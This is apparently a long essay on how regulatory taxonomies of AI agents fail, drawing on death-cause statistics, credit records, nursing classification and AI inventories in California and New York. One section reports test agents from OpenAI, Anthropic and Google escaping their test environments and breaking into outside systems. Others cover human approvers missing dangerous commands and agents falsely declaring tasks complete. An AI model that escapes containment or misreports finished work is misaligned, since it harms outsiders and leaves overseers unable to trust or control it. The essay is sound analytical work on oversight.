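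A nominal approver is harder to detect because somebody does technically consent. If the clerk approves the false bill, it may be an honest mistake. The auditor would need to know whether the clerk sees each bill, has time to check it and can reject one without stopping all the others. Tesla's drivers meet at least part of this standard because they sit at the controls and can override the software during the ride. Someone who receives a list of payments after the money has left can't override them.

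An assessor also cannot detect an undeclared purpose by making a test payment. They would have to compare the seller's description with its advertising, its ready-made templates and how customers use the agent. If a "general office assistant" comes with a template for ranking job applicants, the seller evidently expects customers to use it for recruitment.

None of these checks proves a motive. A firm may have divided its agent for security years before the audit rule existed, or it may have divided it the week before the rule took effect. Dated records of the change would help an investigator decide whether the firm was gaming the rule. But she can require an audit without deciding that, because four agents that can together pay €4,000 without consent pose the same risk whatever the firm's reasons.

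## Systems that fit no class

A taxonomy can misplace an agent even when its builder isn't trying to game the classification. Some agents fit no class, some fit two, and some do things nobody foresaw when officials wrote the scheme. All of these end up in residual categories, whether or not the scheme names them.

### Unknown, unlisted and ambiguous cases

*Enacting silence* (Star and Bowker, 2007) describes residual categories as containing what a system cannot formally represent. *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) lists labels that forms use for them, including "don't know", "refused to answer", "not elsewhere specified" and "incoherent". Each label can cover very different people. Someone whose answers an interviewer marks as incoherent may have Alzheimer's disease, speak another language or be tired of surveys, and a reader of the finished table cannot tell which.

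In *Ambiguity in Knowledge Organization*, Rajan distinguishes three reasons why a case can't be assigned to a class. It may be unknown, like a museum fragment that arrived without documents. It may be known but unlisted, like the first item in a new medium to reach a library. Or it may be ambiguous, for example because it combines two listed things and the form allows only one answer. An assessor who doesn't know what an agent does has to investigate, whereas an unlisted agent needs a new class. If an agent fits two classes, somebody has to write a rule about which takes priority or let the assessor record both.

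Classifiers can also hide such cases. Rajan says they may put a case in a broader category, which loses its details and inflates that category's total, or give it a false synonym, so that it counts as something else. A scheme without an "other" box still has residual cases, but nobody can count them. Rajan therefore sees some merit in keeping the box, whose contents may later turn out to include a class worth naming.

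Designers of taxonomies often leave out categories that would contain few cases. Australia and New Zealand's official list of occupations had 77 "not elsewhere classified" categories for jobs with too few workers to justify their own entry. As Star points out, this rule makes "prime minister" a residual occupation, and a similar rule for diseases would put a rare case of bubonic plague in a residual category. An agent that controls a dam might be equally rare and important.

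Star argues that people mostly treat residual categories as a convenience that lets them concentrate on their main problem, so the contents go unexamined. In the early years of AIDS, doctors associated the disease with gay men, while cases among health workers and blood transfusion recipients remained puzzling and unclassified for several years.

### Deaths without a useful cause

Death statistics show how large a residual category can become. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates what people die of worldwide, calls a recorded cause a "garbage code" if it cannot or should not be the underlying cause of death. *Public health utility of cause of death data* (Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of senility, back pain and sepsis, a complication that can follow from hundreds of diseases and injuries. The paper sorts the codes into four classes by how much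 they reveal about the underlying cause. Sepsis is in the vaguest class, while "unspecified stroke" is in the most specific because the underlying cause can only be one of three kinds of stroke.

The two vaguest classes account for 16.9% of the registered deaths in the data, which cover 1980 to 2019. In 2015, their share ranged from 3.7% to 67.3% depending on the place.

The study reassigns these deaths instead of dropping them. It divides about 40% of all garbage-coded deaths among the causes that doctors did record, in proportion to how often each was recorded. Suppose a region has 450 deaths from heart disease, 270 from cancer, 180 from everything else and 100 with no useful cause. Heart disease accounts for half of the 900 useful records, so it receives 50 of the 100 deaths. Cancer receives 30 and everything else 20. This method assumes that the badly recorded deaths had the same mix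 of causes as the others.

For another 32%, the researchers rely on certificates that list the whole chain of events. To reassign deaths coded as sepsis, they find certificates on which sepsis appears as a later step and estimate the fraction f of deaths from each underlying cause that involved it. If D is the number of deaths from a cause, then

that cause's share of the sepsis deaths = (f × D) / (the sum of f × D over all causes)

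If sepsis was involved in 30% of 1,000 pneumonia deaths and 20% of 500 diabetes deaths, and in no others, pneumonia would account for 300 of the 400 deaths involving sepsis, so it would receive 75% of the deaths coded only as sepsis. Most of the remaining deaths go through a method that looks for specific diagnoses that are unusually rare where a vague one, such as "unspecified cancer", is common.

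Redistribution can greatly change the number of deaths attributed to a cause. Wengler, Gruhl and colleagues (*Redistributing ill-defined causes of death*, 2021) reassigned the 26% of German deaths in 2017 that had ill-defined causes, which more than doubled the totals for lower respiratory infections, diabetes and stroke. Gray, Allebeck and colleagues (*Regional and educational disparities in inaccurately coded deaths in Sweden, 1997–2023*, 2026) examined 2.5 million deaths and found garbage codes, vague or specific, on 25.5% of those in 2023. Among the least educated Swedes, reassignment moved lower respiratory infections from 31st to 10th place among causes of death that year. Over the whole period, it multiplied that group's deaths from these infections by about ten, so most of the corrected figure comes from the statistical model rather than from what doctors wrote.

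The Swedish deaths with garbage codes are not a random sample either. In 2023 doctors used such codes for 26.9% of the least educated people who died and 24.0% of the most educated. A health ministry that ignored these deaths would therefore miss a larger share of deaths among less educated people. Similarly, an office that kept a register of AI agents could leave out the agents it couldn't classify or assume that they resemble the rest, but that assumption is doubtful if they are unclassified because they are unusual.

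### Adults without a credit score

A lender that uses a credit score cut-off such as 620 cannot apply it to an applicant who has no score. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, estimated that 11.0% of American adults, or 25.9 million people, had no credit record in 2010. Kambara and Luce (2025) lowered this estimate to 5.8%, or 13.5 million, in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*.

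The CFPB cannot count people without credit records directly. It subtracts the number of adults with records, which it estimates from a sample, from the number of adults in census data, so any record missing from the sample looks like a person who has none. The sample used in 2015 lacked records that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The 2015 study had also counted people whose files contained only lenders' inquiries, which show no history of using credit. Removing them raised the estimated share of adults without records to 12.0%, and a larger correction, from using a better sample, then lowered it to 5.8%. Overall, the 2015 study undercounted records by less than 6%, but this nearly doubled the residual category of adults without them.

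Most of the people who left the "no record" group still had no score. The share of adults with a record but no score rose from 8.3% to 12.7%, so the total share without a score fell only from 19.3% to 18.5%. In effect, the CFPB had counted millions of people with unscored records as having no record. Some of these records had too little information to score, and others had no recent activity. The CFPB calls them "unscored" rather than "unscorable" because a different model might be able to score them. By 2020, 2.7% of adults had no record and 9.8% had a record but no score, about 32 million people in total.

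To estimate the number of unregistered agents by subtraction, a regulator would first need a count of all agents, and researchers don't agree on what to count. *Defining AI Agents* cites a 2026 article that describes agents as autonomous systems that complete specific tasks and communicate with other agents. Read strictly, that description would exclude the invoice agent if it works alone.

### "Minimal risk" as a residual category

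Broader classes leave fewer cases outside the scheme, but more cases will then fit two classes. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 documents that classify AI risks. It notes that many of these taxonomies put coverage ahead of mutually exclusive classes, while others stayed simple and left some risks out.

Their own scheme has the same problem. It classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, and they coded 21% of the risks as "other". That class includes both risks that people and AI cause jointly and risks whose cause the original document left unclear. If the invoice agent marked a fraudulent bill as correct and the clerk approved it without looking, the loss would belong there too.

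The EU's AI Act has a level for every system because the lowest level includes whatever legislators didn't place in the three higher ones. The European Commission calls this level "minimal or no risk", which suggests that somebody has examined the systems in it and found them harmless. A system may be there because it is harmless, but also because legislators didn't think of its use or because its provider described it misleadingly. The invoice agent probably belongs at this level, along with spam filters, even though, unlike them, it could send the firm's money to a criminal.

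There is a good case for an open level with few duties, because most software that uses AI is routine and no legislature could list every harmless use. A plainer name for that level, such as "not listed", would serve the same purpose without implying that anyone had checked the systems in it.

Some schemes put unforeseen kinds of agents in their bottom tier. ARC, the framework by Liu and colleagues, would usually put them at least in the middle tier, with a kill switch and closer monitoring, because its bottom tier is so hard to qualify for.

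### Agents whose purpose or authority changes

A scheme based on purpose is hard to apply to agents sold without a specific one. The Commission's draft guidelines cover some of these agents, but a provider that consistently excludes high-risk uses can still sell a general office agent, and a customer can change its purpose with one sentence. If an employee of a wholesale firm normally asks the agent to book meetings but one day asks it to rank 40 job applicants, the firm might take on a provider's duties without anyone there having decided to change the agent's purpose.

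A scheme based on authority also has trouble with permissions that change during a task. Suppose several suppliers threaten to stop deliveries unless a firm pays them today. The clerk has no time to check each bill, so she lets the invoice agent pay any amount until the evening. The official register still shows the agent's usual limit of €1,000, so it misses the period when the agent could do the most damage. But if the register showed the highest limit anyone could grant, almost every agent would be in the top class, because a manager can always grant more.

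Rajan reports that Star and Bowker discuss the same difficulty with physical pain that comes and goes. No fixed entry describes such pain, and the system treats anything without an entry as nonexistent. A dated log of each change in an agent's permissions would be more accurate than a single class, but a much less convenient basis for a rule.

### Authority that agents have only together

Builders can deliberately split an agent to stay below a threshold, but a group of agents can also acquire joint authority that nobody planned. Suppose the wholesale firm's purchasing department buys a second agent that keeps the supplier list up to date by reading suppliers' emails. This agent can change a supplier's bank details but cannot make payments, while the invoice agent can pay only into the account on the list. Neither agent can send money to a new account by itself, but a forged email about a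 change of bank might be enough to make them do it together.

Together, the two agents can complete an action that neither could complete alone, and adding up their payment limits would not reveal this. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. A firm with n agents has 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, which is 4 groups for three agents and 1,013 for ten. In most of those groups, the agents have nothing to do with each other, so an assessor could begin with agents that write to and read from the same records, such as the supplier list.

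Current schemes give her little help. The World Economic Forum's playbook treats agents as one system when a company authorizes them to work together, but nobody authorized these two, which only share a list. Slattery and colleagues found that risks from multiple agents appeared in just 7% of the frameworks they reviewed. Neither that figure, which measures attention to the subject, nor this invented example can show how often such accidents happen.

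### Agents still in internal testing

An agent that its developer is still testing may have no class, because most schemes cover agents that companies sell or use. Yet some agents have reached other people's computers during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed passwords or other credentials, apparently treating the companies' systems as part of the exercise (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

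Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026), because the Act exempts research activities. The dispute became urgent in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc attributes the lawyers' doubt to the fact that both companies' incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that reading, developers would be free to experiment under the exemption but would still have to assess what an experiment might do to outsiders.

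The Commission has not yet tested that argument. In early December 2026, a spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the two companies' replies. Formal proceedings could begin that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Under a broad exemption, the Act would do little for a company after someone else's test agent broke into its systems. A narrow exemption could discourage developers from running tests that reveal dangerous behavior, or from disclosing what went wrong. The second concern deserves some weight because the public learned of these incidents from the developers' own statements. But "research" describes why a developer runs an agent, while the danger to outsiders depends on what the agent can reach. Tests of an agent on an isolated computer and of one with a route to the internet could both qualify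 as research.

Extending an authority taxonomy to test agents would not solve this on its own. An agent confined to a test has almost no formal authority over the outside world, so a scheme based only on permission would put it in a low class until it escaped. An assessor would also have to examine the agent's capabilities and how well the test environment contains it.

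## Work that the classes hide

An agent can fit its class exactly even though the class leaves out most of the human work around it. An official register might list the invoice agent as needing a person's approval for payments above €1,000. That entry would not show how many invoices the clerk checks in a day, how long she has for each one, or who sorts out the payments that go wrong.

### How work becomes invisible

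Star and Strauss argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999) that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People judge it by signs such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed situation. Which signs count depends on the setting, and people negotiate over them. A colleague at the next desk might see the clerk phone a supplier about a suspicious bill. A manager who has only the payment log sees the clerk's approval, which looks the same as it would if the clerk had never read the bill.

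According to a summary by the podcast Talking About Organizations, the article describes three situations. People may see the product but not the worker, as when a family notices a clean house and ignores the cleaner. They may see the worker but not the work, or neither. The title "approver" makes the clerk visible but not her checking. Hospital nurses had a similar problem, and in the 1980s some tried to solve it by writing their own classification.

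### Why nurses listed their work

Hospitals that included nursing in the price of the room had little reason to keep records of it. Bowker, Star and Spasser, in *Classifying Nursing Work*, report that nurses' notes were the first records hospitals destroyed after a patient left. Administrators didn't need the notes for their accounts, and doctors considered them irrelevant to research. Many nurses also disliked paperwork because it took time away from patients. Few wrote care plans, even though Medicare and the body that accredits hospitals required them.

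Missing records could cost nurses money. When they filled in for physical therapists at weekends, for example, the payment sometimes went to the therapy department or the hospital's general budget, and sometimes nobody paid for the treatment.

In 1988 a group at the University of Iowa began work on the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC), a standard list of what nurses do. The group published it in 1992 and expanded it in 1996. The original list had 336 interventions, each with a name, a definition and a set of activities. Some, such as stopping a nosebleed, are easy to count. It is harder to count "Humor", whose fifteen activities include finding out what kinds of jokes the patient likes.

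According to Bowker's *Lest we remember*, the Iowa group made three arguments for the list. Researchers could use it to test which kinds of care help which patients. A recognized body of knowledge would help nurses defend their independence as a profession. And hospitals were moving their records onto computers, so any work without a standard name might disappear from them.

The group left leech therapy out of the first edition of its list, despite good research support, because it feared that critics would seize on the treatment's medieval reputation. It added the therapy to the second edition, after the list had gained some respect.

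### What nurses gained and what they risked

The list gave nurses a common vocabulary and official standing. The American Nurses Association recognizes it as one of twelve terminologies and data sets that support nursing practice, according to *Mapping the Diagnosis Axis of an Interface Terminology*. It also gave them a way to price their work. In *Determining Cost of Nursing Interventions*, Dochterman, Bulechek and colleagues (2001) asked nursing experts to rate how long each intervention takes and how much training it requires. They estimated that 54% of the interventions take under 30 minutes and judged that over 70% require a registered nurse's basic education. A hospital could use these ratings to calculate its nursing costs and negotiate payment.

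It is less clear whether the list measures nurses' workloads well. *Use of the Nursing Interventions Classification and Nurses' Workloads*, a review, found only eight reports on the question. Their designs were weak, and the reviewers called the evidence inconclusive.

The ratings that help nurses justify their pay could also help an administrator find quick tasks to give to cheaper staff. Bowker and colleagues warn that hospitals could reassign the supposedly unskilled parts of nursing in this way. But nurses do several things at once. A nurse might cheer up a patient while changing a dressing, and if the hospital gives the dressing to somebody else, the list does not show that the patient has lost the conversation too.

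Detailed records can also change how nurses work. Ina Wagner studied French hospitals where computer systems assigned each care activity a time in minutes. She found that nurses learned to assess patients' needs in terms of working time.

The Iowa group knew about these dangers and deliberately limited the detail in its list. It standardized the interventions but left nurses and hospitals some freedom over the activities within each one. This made it harder for accountants to split a nurse's job into pieces. Some hospitals that tested the list wanted more detail, so that a diagnosis could automatically bring up a fixed set of tasks.

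This history is better evidence that the list exposed nurses to cost-cutting than that it harmed them. Bowker and colleagues show that the designers expected cost-cutters to use the list, but they don't show that any hospital cut nursing jobs because of it. They describe the drawbacks of visibility as "as yet uncertain".

Nursing work that the list omitted may have become even harder to see. The first two editions did not cover administrative care, though *The Invisible Work of Nurses* argues that much of nurses' work is keeping the hospital organized. Before the list existed, a nurse could say that nobody recorded her work, but afterwards an administrator could reply that it was not on the list.

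### What "a human approves each action" leaves out

The best evidence about people who approve agents' actions comes from programming. A coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times a day, for example to run a command or change a file, and the company that supplies the agent can count the answers.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for whole tasks. The high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. If only 3% deserved refusal, a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97%. The rejected plans show that users sometimes refuse, though they may do so because they prefer another approach and not because the plan is dangerous.

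To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

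The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Some may have read the command and assumed, correctly, that it would do no harm in a test. The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate how quickly attention fades. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who approve requests without reading them may reach their fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic also had a reason to publicize poor results, because it was justifying a new default setting that replaces most approval requests with an automated check.

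Independent surveys make the general finding more believable, although they rely on self-reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

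Knowing about the risks does not seem to make developers review their agents' actions more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

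Even a careful reader sometimes cannot make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found 31 in which the request for approval was uninformative. According to the paper, the request typically shows a command but not what it will do to the files. The clerk would have the same difficulty if her screen showed an amount and an account number but no purchase order.

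None of this gives an error rate for the clerk, who sees fewer requests than a programmer and knows her suppliers. But it shows why the agent's class reveals so little about her work. Suppose she receives 60 large bills a day and needs four minutes to compare each one with the order and the delivery note, which takes four hours in total. If her manager allows her one hour, she has a minute for each bill and will have to skip most of the checks. If the firm grows and the agent sends her 120 bills a day, she has 30 seconds for each, although the agent is still in the same class.

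### Supervision that doesn't match a role

Many programmers eventually stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let the company's coding agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

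Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval among experienced users as a change in how they supervise the agent. A new user who approves every step can correct the agent at the next request, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets it work and steps in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but part of the rise may reflect people changing a default setting that never suited them. Those who kept using the product may also have differed all along from those who gave up.

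The figures don't measure how closely anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns. An interruption leaves a record, but someone can spend ten minutes reading the agent's output and decide that all is well without leaving one. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched their agents' output and intervened when needed. Such watching is the kind of work that Star and Strauss describe, because an outsider sees no sign of it.

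The scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang has no good place for such a user. She stops the agent to explain what it has misunderstood and then lets it continue. The agent doesn't wait for her, so she isn't an approver, and she does more than an observer, who can only read the logs and press an off-switch. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. That resembles the work of a collaborator, three levels below an observer.

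A role also describes what a user can do but leaves out the time, knowledge and concentration she needs to do it. Two clerks can both be approvers even if one has an accounting qualification and a quiet office and the other answers the phone all day. The role names may not help much either. Wu and colleagues originally used the five roles in their questionnaire, but replaced them with a plain scale from close supervision to independent work because the people who tested it found the roles difficult and slow to interpret. Only three people tested the questionnaire, though all belonged to the group the roles are supposed to describe.

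Interrupting an agent is also a weaker safeguard when its actions are hard to undo. A programmer can often restore an earlier version of the code, but if the clerk stops the invoice agent after it has paid a fraudster, the money may be gone. A regulator who treated "the user can intervene at any time" as a single level of safety would miss this difference.

### Other work that keeps agents running

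Somebody has to decide in advance what an agent may do without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written at least one rule to allow certain commands. Writing such rules takes foresight, and people may not be good at it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules participants wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than approving each action did, even though participants approved most of the overreach they saw. The wholesale firm's €1,000 limit is a rule of this kind. Someone has to review it when prices rise or a new supplier appears, but the register shows only the limit, not this work.

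People also repair what agents get wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers often found that an agent had declared a task complete when parts were missing or broken. Some 38% chose to work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the job themselves. One developer wrote, "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". Still, 83% said agents reduced their workload. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both the lighter workload and the demanding supervision. A firm that counted only finished tasks would see the saving but not how demanding the supervision was.

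Remote assistance is another example. Most people in San Francisco probably had no reason to think about Waymo's remote staff until the power cut of December 2025 overwhelmed those workers. California's class for autonomous cars does not depend on how many remote workers a service has, so a service with one for every two cars would be in the same class as one with one for every hundred.

There is less evidence on compliance paperwork. Claiming an exception under the EU's AI Act involves some paperwork, and applying for an autonomy certificate would too, but the €400,000 estimate that Yew and colleagues cite covers compliance as a whole and does not separate the writing from the testing. Hospitals offer a rough indication of how much time this kind of work can take. Bowker and colleagues, who consider such figures vague, quote an estimate that nurses spent 28–34% of their time handling information.

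A new classification adds to this work before it saves any. Nurses who tried out the Iowa list along with a new computer system said it was like visiting a different foreign country every day and having to speak the language. They felt they had gone from experts to novices.

### Who gains from a record of this work

If the firm recorded how long the clerk's checks take, she could show that 60 bills need four hours and ask for more time or a colleague. Bowker and colleagues quote a colleague's remark that "numbers beats no numbers every time", and observe that organizations cannot evaluate or reward work that their information systems don't represent.

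A record of her work could also hurt her. A manager who sees that one clerk takes four minutes per bill and another takes two may set a target of two, as if both were doing the same checks. If a fraudulent payment gets through, a log with her name and the time of her click makes her easy to blame, even if the firm never gave her the time or information to catch it. But without a record, she would have little evidence to show that the job was impossible.

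The record would make the firm's agent look less profitable, because the clerk's four hours would count against the money the agent saves. It could also protect the firm in a dispute by showing that somebody had checked the bills. The record would hurt most at a firm whose staff approve bills without checking them, since it would contain hundreds of approvals a few seconds apart.

It also matters who keeps the record. Anthropic could count its users' approvals, and it used the results to argue for asking them less often. That may be right, given how few dangerous commands its testers caught. But the same evidence could support asking fewer, better questions and giving people more time to answer. Salerno and colleagues recommend making consequential actions easier to review, and they warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference when it may be fatigue. Users are poorly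 placed to argue the point from their own data, because only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions.

The Iowa nurses' compromise would suit the clerk only in part. The firm could report the number of bills and the total hours she spends on them, without timing each decision. This would reveal an impossible workload and give her manager less to police. But an auditor who suspects that she approves bills without reading them would want the time of every click, and her manager could use the same figures to make her work faster.

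## What regulators can see through the classes

Regulators rarely watch AI systems at work. They rely mainly on what companies send them, and most schemes require reports only for systems in certain classes, so regulators get none on the rest. California, for example, gets almost no figures on paid rides in Level 2 cars because of the cars' class.

Suppose 200 invoice agents belong in a class that requires owners to report harmful errors, and together they make 40 such errors a year. Fifty owners have wrongly put their agents in a lower class, and those agents make 20 of the errors. The regulator sees 20 errors among 150 agents, or about 13 per 100, when the true rate is 20 per 100. She can send a reminder to an owner in the reporting class who files late, but not to the other fifty, because she doesn't have their names.

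In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott used the word "legibility" for what governments want from such records. States that needed taxes and soldiers promoted permanent surnames, standard measures and maps of land ownership so that officials in the capital could learn about a village without going there. The records included only what officials needed. Foresters' tables, for example, recorded timber but not the fodder, fruit and kindling that villagers took from the same forest. Governments could at least send their own surveyors to map the land, whereas under self-classification regulators rely on builders to classify their own agents.

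### California's empty inventory

A 2023 law requires California's technology department to list the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or plan to buy. The law covers software that uses AI, statistics or data analysis to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, that helps or replaces human judgment. A system is high-risk if the decision it informs or makes has a legal or similarly significant effect, such as on someone's housing, education, job, credit, health care or treatment in the criminal justice system.

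The California Department of Technology contacted 204 agencies for its first inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). None of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system.

This was hard to believe. CalMatters, a California news organization, pointed out in May 2025 that the corrections department used software, including a tool called COMPAS, to score most prisoners' risk of reoffending. In 2020 the state's employment department paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after software from Thomson Reuters scored their claims for signs of fraud. A state analysis later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The employment department would not tell CalMatters whether it still used the software.

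Jonathan Porat, chief technology officer of the California Department of Technology, told CalMatters that it was up to each agency to interpret the law. "I only know what they report back up to us," he said. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* for agencies gives worked examples of high-risk systems but refers anyone who needs help interpreting the law to their own lawyers.

The 97% response rate measured only the share of agencies that returned the form. The department could name the six that had not replied and planned to contact their executives, but it had no similar way to pursue an agency that had wrongly answered "none".

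The next inventory, California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, came out in June 2026. The department surveyed 182 agencies, counting the state university's campuses as one agency this time. It excused seven, mostly because another agency had answered for them, and the other 175 replied. Four agencies reported eight systems between them:

| Agency | Systems | Status |
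|---|---|---|
| Corrections and Rehabilitation | COMPAS, a second risk score, and a tool that recommends penalties for parole violations | In use |
| California State University | Exam monitoring and detection of AI-written essays | In use |
| California State University | A language model that checked job applications | Discontinued trial |
| Employment Development | Thomson Reuters fraud detection for unemployment claims | In use |
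| Cannabis Control | A check for packaging that might appeal to children | In development |

The number of high-risk systems California reported using rose from zero to six in about a year, but according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*, the state had used some of them for several years, and COMPAS for at least a decade. Both inventories quote the same legal definition, so the number rose mainly because agencies applied it differently.

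The error may not have been deliberate. The law lists six areas of life after the word "including", so they are only examples. A hurried official could easily read them as a complete list and decide that unemployment benefits were not on it. When the employment department did declare its fraud software, it had to write in "unemployment insurance" as a separate category.

The new entries give the legislature details that an answer of "none" left out. According to the corrections department's entry for its second risk score, people with the highest score cannot join two programs that help prisoners return to the community, and parole officers supervise them more strictly. The department cannot change a score that the software has calculated, and anyone who wants to appeal has to go to the county that supplied the criminal record. The department wrote these descriptions itself, but legislators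 can at least ask questions about them.

### What follow-up interviews can find

The technology department did more checking for the new inventory. It met agencies that had declared a high-risk system and asked whether the relevant features were switched on, whom the output affected and how staff used it. It also helped agencies correct their answers. Six agencies then withdrew all seven systems they had declared.

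Most of the withdrawn declarations look like false alarms. One agency had declared its cybersecurity software, and the California Science Center had declared a system whose automated features were disabled. The transport department withdrew two tools that it uses for general research, not for decisions about individuals. The technology department agreed with all seven withdrawals and published the agencies' reasons so outsiders can judge them too, but some of the reasons reveal little. The finance department, for example, said that its tool for analyzing bills does not materially affect any individual or produce a simplified output for decisions, but did not say what the tool does produce.

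Interviews of this kind are good at finding systems that don't belong on the list but poor at finding ones that are missing from it, because an agency had to declare something before it was interviewed. Ten agencies did. The other 165 that replied declared nothing, and the inventory describes no interviews with them. No agency declared anything in the first survey, so the same procedure would have led to no interviews then.

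According to KPBS, the technology department said it found more systems because it evaluated agencies' responses more thoroughly, including by meeting with the agencies. Meetings may have uncovered another system at an agency that had already declared one, and the department also accepted late declarations. But meetings alone can't explain why agencies that had previously answered "none" came forward. Press coverage may have helped, since four of the six systems in use belong to the two departments whose answers CalMatters had publicly questioned.

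To find omissions, the department would have to question some of the agencies that declared nothing. If ten of the 165 had overlooked a high-risk system, interviewing 20 at random would give the department about a 74% chance of including at least one of the ten. It would need to ask each agency what software it runs, because an agency that has misunderstood the definition would probably repeat its mistake if asked only whether it has anything high-risk.

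Even a perfect survey would leave out a lot. The law does not cover the courts, local governments or the University of California. KPBS notes that the new inventory also omits an AI assistant for state employees called Poppy and the state university's contract for ChatGPT. Those two omissions may be correct, since drafting a document usually has no legal effect on anyone. But except for the seven withdrawn systems, a reader can't tell whether an agency judged an unlisted tool harmless or never considered it.

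### New York's missing audits

California's inventory covers government agencies, while New York City tried to make private employers disclose their use of hiring software. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, Local Law 144 bars employers from using this software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

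The audit compares how often a tool favors people of different sexes and races. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through a screening tool, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

Whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the tool must "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when an employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties. An employer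 could also escape the duties by saying that its recruiters give the score slightly less weight than a candidate's experience, a claim that an outsider could hardly check.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job seeker could learn under this law. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, with only 11 employers publishing both.

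This looks like mass disobedience, but Wright and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. An employer might have no audit report online because it:

- does not use such a tool
- has never heard of the law
- has decided that the law does not cover its tool
- is still looking for an auditor
- has had an audit and is keeping the results private
- has published the report where nobody can find it

A notice may also be missing from an employer's website because the employer sends it directly to candidates. Some employers with no posted notice are breaking the law and others are not, but their websites don't show which. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an investigator finds no evidence of compliance but can't call it non-compliance without knowing whether the law applies. The term describes what the public knows about an employer, though the employer may know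 whether it is breaking the law.

The employers' replies didn't settle the matter. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, which may be an effect of the law. Another employer had published an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

### What 18 reports out of 391 could mean

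Let p be the share of the 391 employers that the law covers. If all 18 employers that published reports were covered, then

share of covered employers with a published report = 18 / (391 × p)

Nobody knows p, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of employers covered | Covered employers | Share of those with a report | Covered employers without a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 391 | 5% | 373 |
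| 50% | about 196 | 9% | about 178 |
| 10% | about 39 | 46% | about 21 |
| 5% | about 20 | 92% | about 2 |

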